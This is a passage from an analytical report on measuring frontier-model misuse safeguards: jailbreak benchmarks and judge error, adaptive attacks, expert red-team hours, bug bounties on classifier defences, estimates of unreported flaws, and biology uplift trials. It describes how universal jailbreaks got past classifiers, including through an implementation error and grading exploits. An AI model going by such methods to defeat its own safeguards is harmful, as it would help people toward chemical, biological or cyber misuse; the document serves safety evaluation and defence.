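The bound also applies to the average effort a search takes, and some attackers will succeed sooner by luck. If three candidates in 1,000 are universal, about a quarter of attackers will find one within their first 100 tries.

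FAR.AI concluded that the cost of breaking a model varies "over a hundredfold". That figure compares the $58 average with the $14,200 lower bound, which were calculated differently. In the table, the bound is 69 to 139 times the cost for Grok 4.5 and 24 to 46 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true gap may be much larger, since nobody knows how far the costs for the two stronger models exceed the bound.

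### The judge and the bar

A response counted as a success only if an automated judge rated it compliant, relevant to the goal, and specific enough to contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. To validate the judge, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand, and their labels matched the judge's on 89% of them. The judge missed 33% of the real successes in biology and 11% in cyber, and most of its false positives were in chemistry.

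Those rates were calculated after the team relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human labeller had disagreed, and changed 18 labels in the judge's favour. The team did not recheck the cases in which the two agreed, so relabelling could only reduce the measured errors, and it lowered the overall miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%.

Such a high miss rate makes the 75% bar much stricter than it looks. If the misses are random, an attack must succeed on about 98% of goals to score 75% on average. In biology, an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average and would clear the bar about one time in twelve. Some of the zeros in biology could therefore come from the judge missing successful attacks, so the biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are weaker evidence of good safeguards than they appear. The judge's misses may not fully explain the zeros, though,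 because the ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 did clear the bar and the biology miss rate is uncertain (23% to 46%, from 60 responses).

The judge's miss rate is unknown for the best-defended models. The hand-labelled sample included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none of them counted as a real jailbreak after a second check, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses jailbreaks of these models.

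No one checked whether the harmful answers were correct, either. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, though Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this effect shrinks as models become more capable.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running a new search against each model would have cost too much. It presents the result as a minimum that every released model ought to meet. Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break the strongest models in weeks. FAR.AI needs a few hours at most to break models with public weights, and it left them out of the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. In an earlier test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's attacks on one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts in every domain.

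### Adaptive attacks on three Anthropic models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) included adaptive attacks. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. An open-weight model with its refusals removed carried out each attack. A panel of five models from different companies then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that at least four judged harmful.

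Fixed templates, the kind of attack closest to FAR.AI's, almost never worked. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Attacks in which the attacker model rewrote each request did better. All three models faced two of these, an adaptive search and a one-shot attack that uses no feedback:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
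| One-shot attack | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot attack, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1 did worst, although it is the newest of the three models. The one-shot attack worked almost as well against it as the adaptive attack did. About half of the adaptive attack's successes against both Fable models came at the first step of the search, so a defence that triggers only after a long series of suspicious attempts would have missed them.

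Franco argues that Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search comes mostly from answering less often. This is useful for understanding the model, but an empty response gives an attacker no help, so the unadjusted rate is the better measure of residual risk. The adjusted rate suggests what could happen if Anthropic loosened the safeguards, though even that is uncertain because the requests Fable 5 declined were not necessarily similar to the ones it answered.

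The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a serious weakness because Franco ran that test some months later with a newer attacker model, which may have been more effective. The ranking also depends on the panel of judges. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the cases it saw, and the most lenient 67%. If one vote out of five is enough, Opus 4.8 becomes the worst of the three, but Fable 5 remains the best at every threshold. The panel saw only answers selected by a model that scored the attacks as they ran, so the true rates could be higher.

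These results are consistent with FAR.AI's zeros because Franco counted single requests that produced a harmful answer, while FAR.AI looked for one attack that works on most requests in a domain. Most of Franco's requests also have little to do with catastrophic misuse. They include hate speech, copyright infringement and bad medical advice, and biological and chemical weapons have no category of their own. In cybersecurity, where Anthropic had added strict classifiers, the two attacks together succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against Opus 4.8. On requests to develop exploits, the rates were zero for both Fable models and 22% for Opus 4.8. An overall success rate hides this difference, so the category's rate is a better basis for estimating the risk of a serious cyber attack.

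### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

Chouldechova and colleagues say success rates can be compared only if they refer to the same quantity and the measurements of it are valid. They liken comparing rates from different numbers of tries to comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Two 2026 studies show how badly comparisons can fail when testers ignore either condition.

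*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 published attacks, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. It sets the budget in calls because outsiders can count them and each call gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker and close the account. On a small Llama model, an attack guided by another model succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, against 43.5% for simple repeated sampling. After 100 calls, repeated sampling was ahead, by 96.0% to 91.5%. Which attack works better therefore depends on how many calls an attacker can make before being banned, and someone with many accounts can make more.

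The most efficient attack needed fewer than four calls per request on average, but it used the attacker's own model heavily to prepare them, so counting calls understates the effort involved. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures computing power instead, and finds that some models that look robust by number of queries fail badly on this measure. The computing power needed to break a single model also varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. He and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against budget. This is much more useful for estimating risk than a single rate, because an analyst can read off the success rate for the number of tries a particular kind of attacker could make.

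*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored the same attacks with different judges. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, and in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only rephrased the request. They also sent requests without a jailbreak to an older Llama model, 100 times each. The first judge counted every request as a success, and the second counted half of them. In another experiment, one attack went from 32 percentage points ahead to 50 behind when the researchers changed the number of tries, but they changed the attack's search procedure at the same time.

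All of these experiments used small or older models and milder standard requests than FAR.AI's, so their absolute rates are weak evidence about current flagship models.

### Newer models and vendors' rankings

FAR.AI's July results predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of these and reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because the tracker counts one success on one request as a "break". If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give about an even chance of at least one chemical break on GPT-6.2 Astra, but one break is still far from a method that works on most requests.

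Gray Swan and several other companies that publish such results sell AI security, so they profit if customers worry about the models they use. This does not make their tests wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how each one defines success. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco reached success rates of up to 88% on questions about biological weapons. Two days after it was published, FAR.AI announced that it had found no universal biological jailbreak on four flagship models. Cisco's 88% is the highest rate for any model, not a typical one, and obtaining some information about a weapon is a much lower bar than finding a universal jailbreak.

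F5 Labs, another security vendor, ranks Grok 4.7 High third among leading models in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, just behind two Claude models. FAR.AI had found Grok 4.5 the easiest to break of the four models it tested. The newer Grok may have better safeguards, but F5 Labs says its rankings combine security with performance, so a high rank is not evidence of low misuse risk.

Independent rankings can also mix different measures and test conditions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of 56 models that rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise its score by making its model answer more harmless requests, even if the model resists attacks no better. The index also compares commercial models as their developers serve them with open-weight models run without any classifiers. Testing without classifiers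 is realistic for an attacker who downloads the weights, but not for one who uses the same model through a company that adds its own filters.

Any of these results can also go out of date without a new model being announced, so each needs a test date as well as a model name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats the same 542 biology prompts on a range of models over time. Most scores barely moved between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

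## Human red teams and bug bounties

Automated tests mostly leave out attackers who study one system for days and change tactics when an attempt fails. To learn what such attackers could do, developers and governments commission experts to attack models, and some developers also run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay anyone who reports a weakness. Human testing is slow and expensive, so it yields only a handful of breaks per model. But unlike a success rate on prepared attacks, it can show how much work a break takes.

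### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacks the safeguards on leading companies' models with the companies' agreement. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

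UK AISI reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the earlier model, while developing a new one for the later model took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the two attacks worked about equally well.

The direction of that change is more believable than its size, because the comparison uses only one break of each model. If an expert has the same chance of succeeding in every minute of work, two times that differ 40-fold are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. The two times also measure different things, since looking up a known jailbreak is much quicker than inventing one. If somebody published the seven-hour jailbreak, then until the developer fixed it, the next attacker might need only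 minutes.

In the same report, experts often found a model's safeguards much easier to break outside biology, and even within one category of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Basic, widely available techniques were enough to break the safeguards on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours. Safeguards on models with public weights took very little time to break. UK AISI attributes most of this variation to how much work the developer put into its defences. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

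Cyber safeguards were still weak against experts in 2026. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and we do not know how long it would take to jailbreak the final ones.

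UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards over several rounds, with OpenAI making fixes in between. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that these did not appear to weaken the model's hacking skills. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, so an automated search that finds nothing evidently doesn't rule out jailbreaks that experts can find within hours.

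Those experts had help that a criminal would lack. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, they knew the exact wording of its policy, and they saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. For earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI had also given UK AISI versions of the model with some guardrails removed and switched off certain protections so that testers could examine the rest separately. This kind of access helps testers find flaws and can show how much each layer contributes. But it makes the hours harder to interpret, because there is no agreed way to convert time with inside access into time without it.

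A refusal rate can't substitute for a measurement of expert hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone trying prepared attacks of this kind at random would need about 12 tries on average to get past the model's refusals, up from about 2.4. That is a real improvement, but we can't infer from it whether an expert writing new attacks would need six hours or sixty. The hours needed may also fall as tools improve. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

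### Why hours tell more than a pass

If UK AISI had reported only whether each model passed or failed, every model would have had the same result, and the model that took ten minutes to break would have looked as weak as the one that took seven hours.

A pass is not very informative either, because it depends on when the testers stopped. Suppose that a team needs 50 hours on average to break system A and 500 hours to break system B, with a constant chance of success in each hour. If the team has only 40 hours, A survives 45% of the time and B 92%, so a pass only doubles the odds that the team is facing B. If the team instead works until it succeeds, a break after 10 hours favours A by about 8 to 1, and a break after 300 hours favours B by about 22 to 1.

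Red-team results are a useful measure of safeguards only if the team's skill is known and the definition of a break stays the same. UK AISI has broken every earlier system it tested, which largely answers Kaur's complaint that developers seldom check their red teams against a weak model. If UK AISI one day fails to break a system, that will be evidence that the system is harder to break than the earlier ones.

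OpenAI says that many of its outside red-teamers build up knowledge of its safeguards from launch to launch. If such a team takes six hours to get past one model's safeguards and six hours again for the next model's, the newer safeguards are probably stronger, because the team knew more the second time.

Hours are also a more useful measure for estimating risk. At an illustrative $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work cost $1,400, which would hardly deter a well-funded group. The expert is harder to find than the money. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer, so a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may stop most people who act alone but do little against a group that can recruit one expert.

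### Two attempts to break the same kind of defence

Bug bounties attract many different attackers, but the organizers give up control over who takes part. The best-documented series of bounties tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty on a prototype, run with the bounty company HackerOne. The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's answers on a checklist of details. The researchers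 estimate from usage logs and surveys that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The widely quoted "3,000 hours" is a cautious figure from the low end of that range.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but none answered more than five when answers had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's. Many of the best reports gained points by exploiting the grading rather than by defeating the classifiers.

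One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers excluded it because it relied on an implementation error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. That is reasonable when judging the classifiers as a method, but an estimate of residual risk should include the jailbreak, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in any part of the system.

Sharma and colleagues also used the results to make a rough estimate of risk. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a complex process, the highest rate any participant achieved. If only detailed answers help and the steps are independent, an attacker gets through ten steps 0.6% of the time. They present the model as an illustration, and its assumption of independence is weak. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions and four on the hardest,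 so an attacker would probably get stuck on only one or two steps and could look for those answers elsewhere.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was far too much for a product any company could sell. Anthropic then developed a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model without classifiers. In February 2025, it gave the public a week to attack a system protected by the new technique.

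Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of the challenge, which consisted of eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, then four participants got through all eight questions on the sixth and seventh. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline universal jailbreak, which needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer for the last one. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winning teams $55,000 in total.

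People may have broken the safeguard because Anthropic loosened it, but the evidence for this is weak. The 339 participants who answered at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the public challenge. If both systems had been equally hard to break per hour, and one universal jailbreak had been found between them, there would have been a nearly 50% chance of it being found in the public challenge.

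The questions also covered one type of weapon, compared with four in the earlier bounty. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas earlier participants got one retry with feedback. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could only check an answer by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

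The measured effort behind the universal jailbreak depends on who counts as an attacker. It took 3,700 hours of collective work if we count only people who answered at least one question, and more than 10,000 hours if we count all 13,960 users who tried the challenge.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four successive designs, so their rates can be compared. It defines a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The ranges below are 95% intervals calculated from the paper's counts, assuming that attempts are independent.

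| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 4 |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 1 |
| Cheap screen, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 0 |

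Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production version is the most robust of the four. The counts support this but are too small to establish it. If the production version were as easy to break as the oldest design, it would still do this well by chance about 15% of the time. At the oldest design's rate of four full universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, a test of 198,000 attempts would find none about a third of the time. These figures understate the uncertainty, because many attempts came from the same people.

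The campaigns also differed. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave participants practice questions with their grading checklists, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrow ones. The classifiers also protected different models. Most of these changes should have helped people find universal jailbreaks, so the improvement is probably real, but readers can't determine its size from the table.

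A system no longer has to turn away nearly half its users to do well against red-teamers. The production version refused 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial, and Anthropic says it adds only about 1% to computing costs.

Paid participants in the bounty made more than half a million attempts without finding a universal jailbreak for the third design. According to a footnote, a few experts working outside the bounty did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the production version, which drew about 1,736 hours of attacks, a clean record in the bounty should therefore carry less weight than the number of hours suggests.

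Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much jailbreaks can degrade a model's answers. On a graduate-level science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. But UK AISI's jailbreaks kept the model's accuracy close to normal, so skilled attackers can avoid most of this loss.

Anthropic ran another bounty on Claude Fable 5 before its release, which drew over 1,000 hours of attacks. Even if 1,000 hours pass without a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be about one every 330 hours, by the rule of three. After the model returned from its suspension, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks so that researchers could report weaknesses in the version customers use.

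OpenAI has run bounties for biology as well. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and it made a similar offer for GPT-5. Participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders can learn little about the safeguards from the prize alone. They would need to know how many people tried, for how long, and how many of the ten questions the most successful participant got answered.

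### What a prize says about the cost of an attack

If a prize goes unclaimed, finding a jailbreak presumably costs more than the prize is worth. The argument is sound in principle, but the floor is lower than it looks. People who care only about money will take part if their chance of success times the expected payment exceeds the cost of their time. If capable people stay away, then

average cost per success > prize × chance that a success earns the prize

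Suppose a developer offers $25,000 only to the first person who finds a jailbreak, and people think a successful attempt has a one in five chance of being first. An unclaimed prize then shows only that finding a jailbreak costs more than $5,000 on average. Paying the same advertised sum for every distinct jailbreak would raise that lower bound.

The floor also applies only to people who heard of the offer and were allowed to take part, and it fails if someone else pays more. A person who can sell a working jailbreak for $100,000 will not report it for $25,000, so the developer will get no report, just as if the jailbreak did not exist.

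Actual payments are an even worse guide to cost. Anthropic's first programme paid $95,000 for about 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, and the public challenge paid about $15 an hour. Skilled security testers can charge far more, so many participants must have come for reputation, fun or the hope of a large prize. If we value the public challenge's 3,700 hours at $100 each, the universal jailbreak took $370,000 worth of labour, although the prize for it was $20,000.

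Counting only the successful finder's time can give a much smaller figure. In the later campaign against separate input and output classifiers, people who found a full universal jailbreak reported spending 27 hours on average, which would cost $2,700 at the same rate. For the production version, the person who found the one high-risk flaw spent 30 hours, while all participants together spent 1,736. Because the shorter times cover only people who succeeded, and someone planning an attack does not know whether they will succeed, the expected cost is closer to the collective figure for an average participant and closer to the individual figure for someone with a record of success.

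Anthropic's top bug bounty prize has risen from $15,000, in an early bounty on an unreleased safeguard, to $25,000 for the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then to $35,000. We would expect this if jailbreaks were becoming harder to find, but also if Anthropic had more money and more at stake.

### Who takes part, and what they are paid to find

Anthropic chose the participants in its first programme for their experience, available time and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Those are sensible criteria for granting access to a system you are trying to protect, but they leave out the people whose behaviour we want to predict. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their group represents only some potential adversaries. It may have included better jailbreakers than most terrorist groups could find, but fewer people with the scientific training to recognise which answers would really help.

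The questions in a bounty also have to be safe to share, because a developer can hardly give several hundred strangers a list of the most dangerous things to ask. Those in the first programme were about weapons but were not hazardous in themselves. The developer therefore has to infer from safer questions how easily people could get the information that worries it most.

Payment rules also affect the results. In the first programme, participants earned the reward once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, and Sharma and colleagues note that better incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. Anthropic later added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail. It also cut the payment for narrow jailbreaks, which gave people less reason to report them, so a fall in such reports would be weak evidence that narrow jailbreaks had become rarer.

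Some features of bounties make the attacker's task easier than it would be in real life. Participants often know how the safeguards work, get feedback on their answers and need not fear the police. Other features make the task harder, such as a deadline, a fixed set of questions and a rule that participants must use one method for all of them, when a real attacker could use a different jailbreak for each question. There is no reason to think that these differences cancel out, and we know of no factor that would correct for them, so a bounty's success rate can't be used to estimate the success rate among criminals.

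Rules that limit what finders may disclose make the results harder for outsiders to check. Secrecy can also affect how serious a flaw appears. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks gives the lowest discoverability score to a method that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. This makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the same method, so the developer needs to know how often different people discover the same flaw.

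### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for two teams that search for jailbreaks independently. If team A finds a flaws, team B finds b, and m flaws are on both lists, the share of B's flaws that A also found is m/b. This is an estimate of the share of all flaws that A found, so

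total flaws ≈ a × b / m

If team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15 and 5 of these are the same, there are about 60 flaws in total. The teams have found 30 of them, so about 30 remain. If they had 10 in common instead, the total would be about 30 and only about 5 would remain.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is surely false for jailbreaks. If a model has 20 easy flaws that every team finds and 100 hard ones that each team has a 5% chance of finding, two teams will each find about 25 flaws and have about 20 in common. The formula then gives a total of 31, when the true number is 120. A large overlap may therefore mean only that both teams found the easy flaws, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

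Communication between finders has the same effect, because people who share techniques online will report the same flaws even when many others exist. Paying only the first person to report a flaw can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Later finders have little reason to report it, so the overlap looks too small and the estimated total is too large. Developers who want to use this method should pay something for duplicate reports, or at least record them.

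If a developer records duplicate reports, it can also estimate the chance that the next valid report will describe a new flaw. The chance is roughly the number of flaws reported exactly once, divided by the number of reports. If 12 of 40 reports describe a flaw that no one else reported, the next report has about a 30% chance of describing a new one. The developer can use this estimate to decide whether further testing is worth paying for, without having to guess the total number of flaws.

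Outside programmes could supply the second list. 0DIN, which runs its own bounty, says that 11 jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. If Anthropic disclosed how many of these jailbreaks its own bounty had found, we would have a first estimate of what that bounty missed. Someone would first have to verify all 11, since public claims can be wrong. For example, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had traced some outputs in another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 to a different source.

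All of these estimates depend on a clear rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw. A workable rule is to count them as one if a single fix stops both.

Repeated rounds of testing and fixing offer another approach, which fisheries use when they keep catching fish without putting them back. If there are few flaws, each round should find fewer than the last. When two rounds involve equal effort and the developer fixes everything from the first, the estimated total is

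total flaws ≈ (first round)² / (first round − second round)

If one round of testing finds ten flaws and the next finds six, the formula suggests a total of 25, of which 9 remain. If both rounds find ten, it gives no upper limit. OpenAI says it fixed everything that four private red teams found in more than a month of testing GPT-5.6. But UK AISI kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks round after round, and without a published count for each round, there is no sign that they were running out. Fixes can also create new flaws, so more may remain than the formula suggests.

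A developer's own monitoring can serve as one of the two teams. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is a continuing bounty on deployed systems that aims, in part, to test whether the company's monitoring detects the weaknesses participants find. If monitoring had flagged 8 of 10 reported jailbreaks before the reports arrived, it might be catching about 80% of all jailbreaks. The estimate will be too high if criminals hide their activity better than bounty hunters, who have no reason to hide theirs.

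## Uplift studies with and without safeguards

A jailbreak helps an attacker only as much as the answers it unlocks do. Red teams and bounties show how hard those answers are to get, while uplift studies try to measure how much the answers help, which is the gap between p₀ and p₁.

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to use either the model or only ordinary tools, usually a search engine. If participants chose for themselves, those who used AI might be more skilled or more motivated. Everyone then attempts the same stand-in for the harmful task, such as growing a harmless virus or writing an attack plan that nobody will carry out. Graders record whether each person finished, how long it took, or how good the result was, without knowing who had access to the model.

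Completion is closest to what p₀ and p₁ mean, but the comparison is very imprecise if hardly anyone finishes. Quality scores can detect smaller differences, but a higher-scoring plan may still fail.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six participants could use the web, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from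 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore found no uplift on its main measure, but the result is compatible with models raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17% or cutting it to below 2%.

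The interval is this wide because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results lean towards modest uplift. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but excluding dropouts weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. When the researchers broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, more people completed the step with models than without on 21 of them. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models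 multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not do better in cell culture, and the group with models found them less helpful in week eight than in week two.

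### Why this does not clear later models

Newer models may no longer make mistakes such as giving wrong DNA sequences. The participants were also beginners at using AI, with four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. More practised users, or models connected to specialised biology tools, might do much better. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

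The trial also does not cover people with some training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with university-level biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

Better benchmark scores would not prove that the uplift has grown, however. Models already outscored experts on several biology benchmarks in mid-2025, when the trial found little uplift. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out. The trial took eight weeks of laboratory time, so those models would probably be out of date by publication.

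### Much larger uplift at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models of about the same age on biology tasks that can be done entirely at a computer. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternating between having and not having access to models. Another 47, who could program, did longer coding tasks either with or without models. Models raised average accuracy from about 5% to 17%. On questions about practical work with human pathogens, novices scored 41% with models and 10% without, while experts without models scored 31%.

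In the study, novices' accuracy rose a little over threefold with models. The headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The results on written questions depend on only ten people, however many questions each answered.

The only task set without uplift was a long virology problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search the literature, where the models would have helped. If so, models help most with finding and applying information, and the laboratory trial shows how much work remains after that. But the models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices missed some of the available uplift. People who learn to trust the models more, or let them work as agents, could gain more from the same systems.

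### Developers' own trials

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the most recent developer trial, which is also one of the smallest. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, Reflection's new open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would be about 1.1. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

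Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no web-only group, but one wasn't strictly necessary, because people who score zero with a model can't have gained much from it. The small sample weakens the conclusion, though. Even if nobody in a group of ten does well, the true share of people who would could be as high as about a quarter, and in this trial one person did fairly well. That person matters more for misuse risk than the eight in the same group who scored zero.

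Amazon's trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), was much larger. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. In each domain, one group planned with an unreleased model, a second planned with a search engine, and a third started with the search engine and revised their plans with the model a day later. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

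Amazon counted uplift as material only if both kinds of help raised a score by at least 10% of its scale and each rise was statistically significant after correction for the many scores compared. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In chemistry, the model helped people improve the practical side of existing plans but not the science. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas.

Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. But these criteria also make a finding of uplift unlikely, because each group had only about 45 people per domain and had to meet several of them at once, so "no material uplift" in biology is a weaker claim than "no uplift".

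Earlier trials were mostly small or used much weaker models, so their results provide very little evidence about the models of 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and that this contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections. They say such earlier studies had around 8 to 10 participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had 100 participants and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over the web. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between teams that planned biological attacks with and without models from the summer of 2023.

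### From pre-mitigation to post-mitigation uplift

Hong and colleagues switched the classifiers off, and Amazon's main trial tested the model before the company had added protections in response to the results. The public uses a different system, and developers usually infer what its safeguards do to uplift instead of measuring it. In the notation used so far, the inference is roughly

post-mitigation uplift = s × (pⱼ − p₀)

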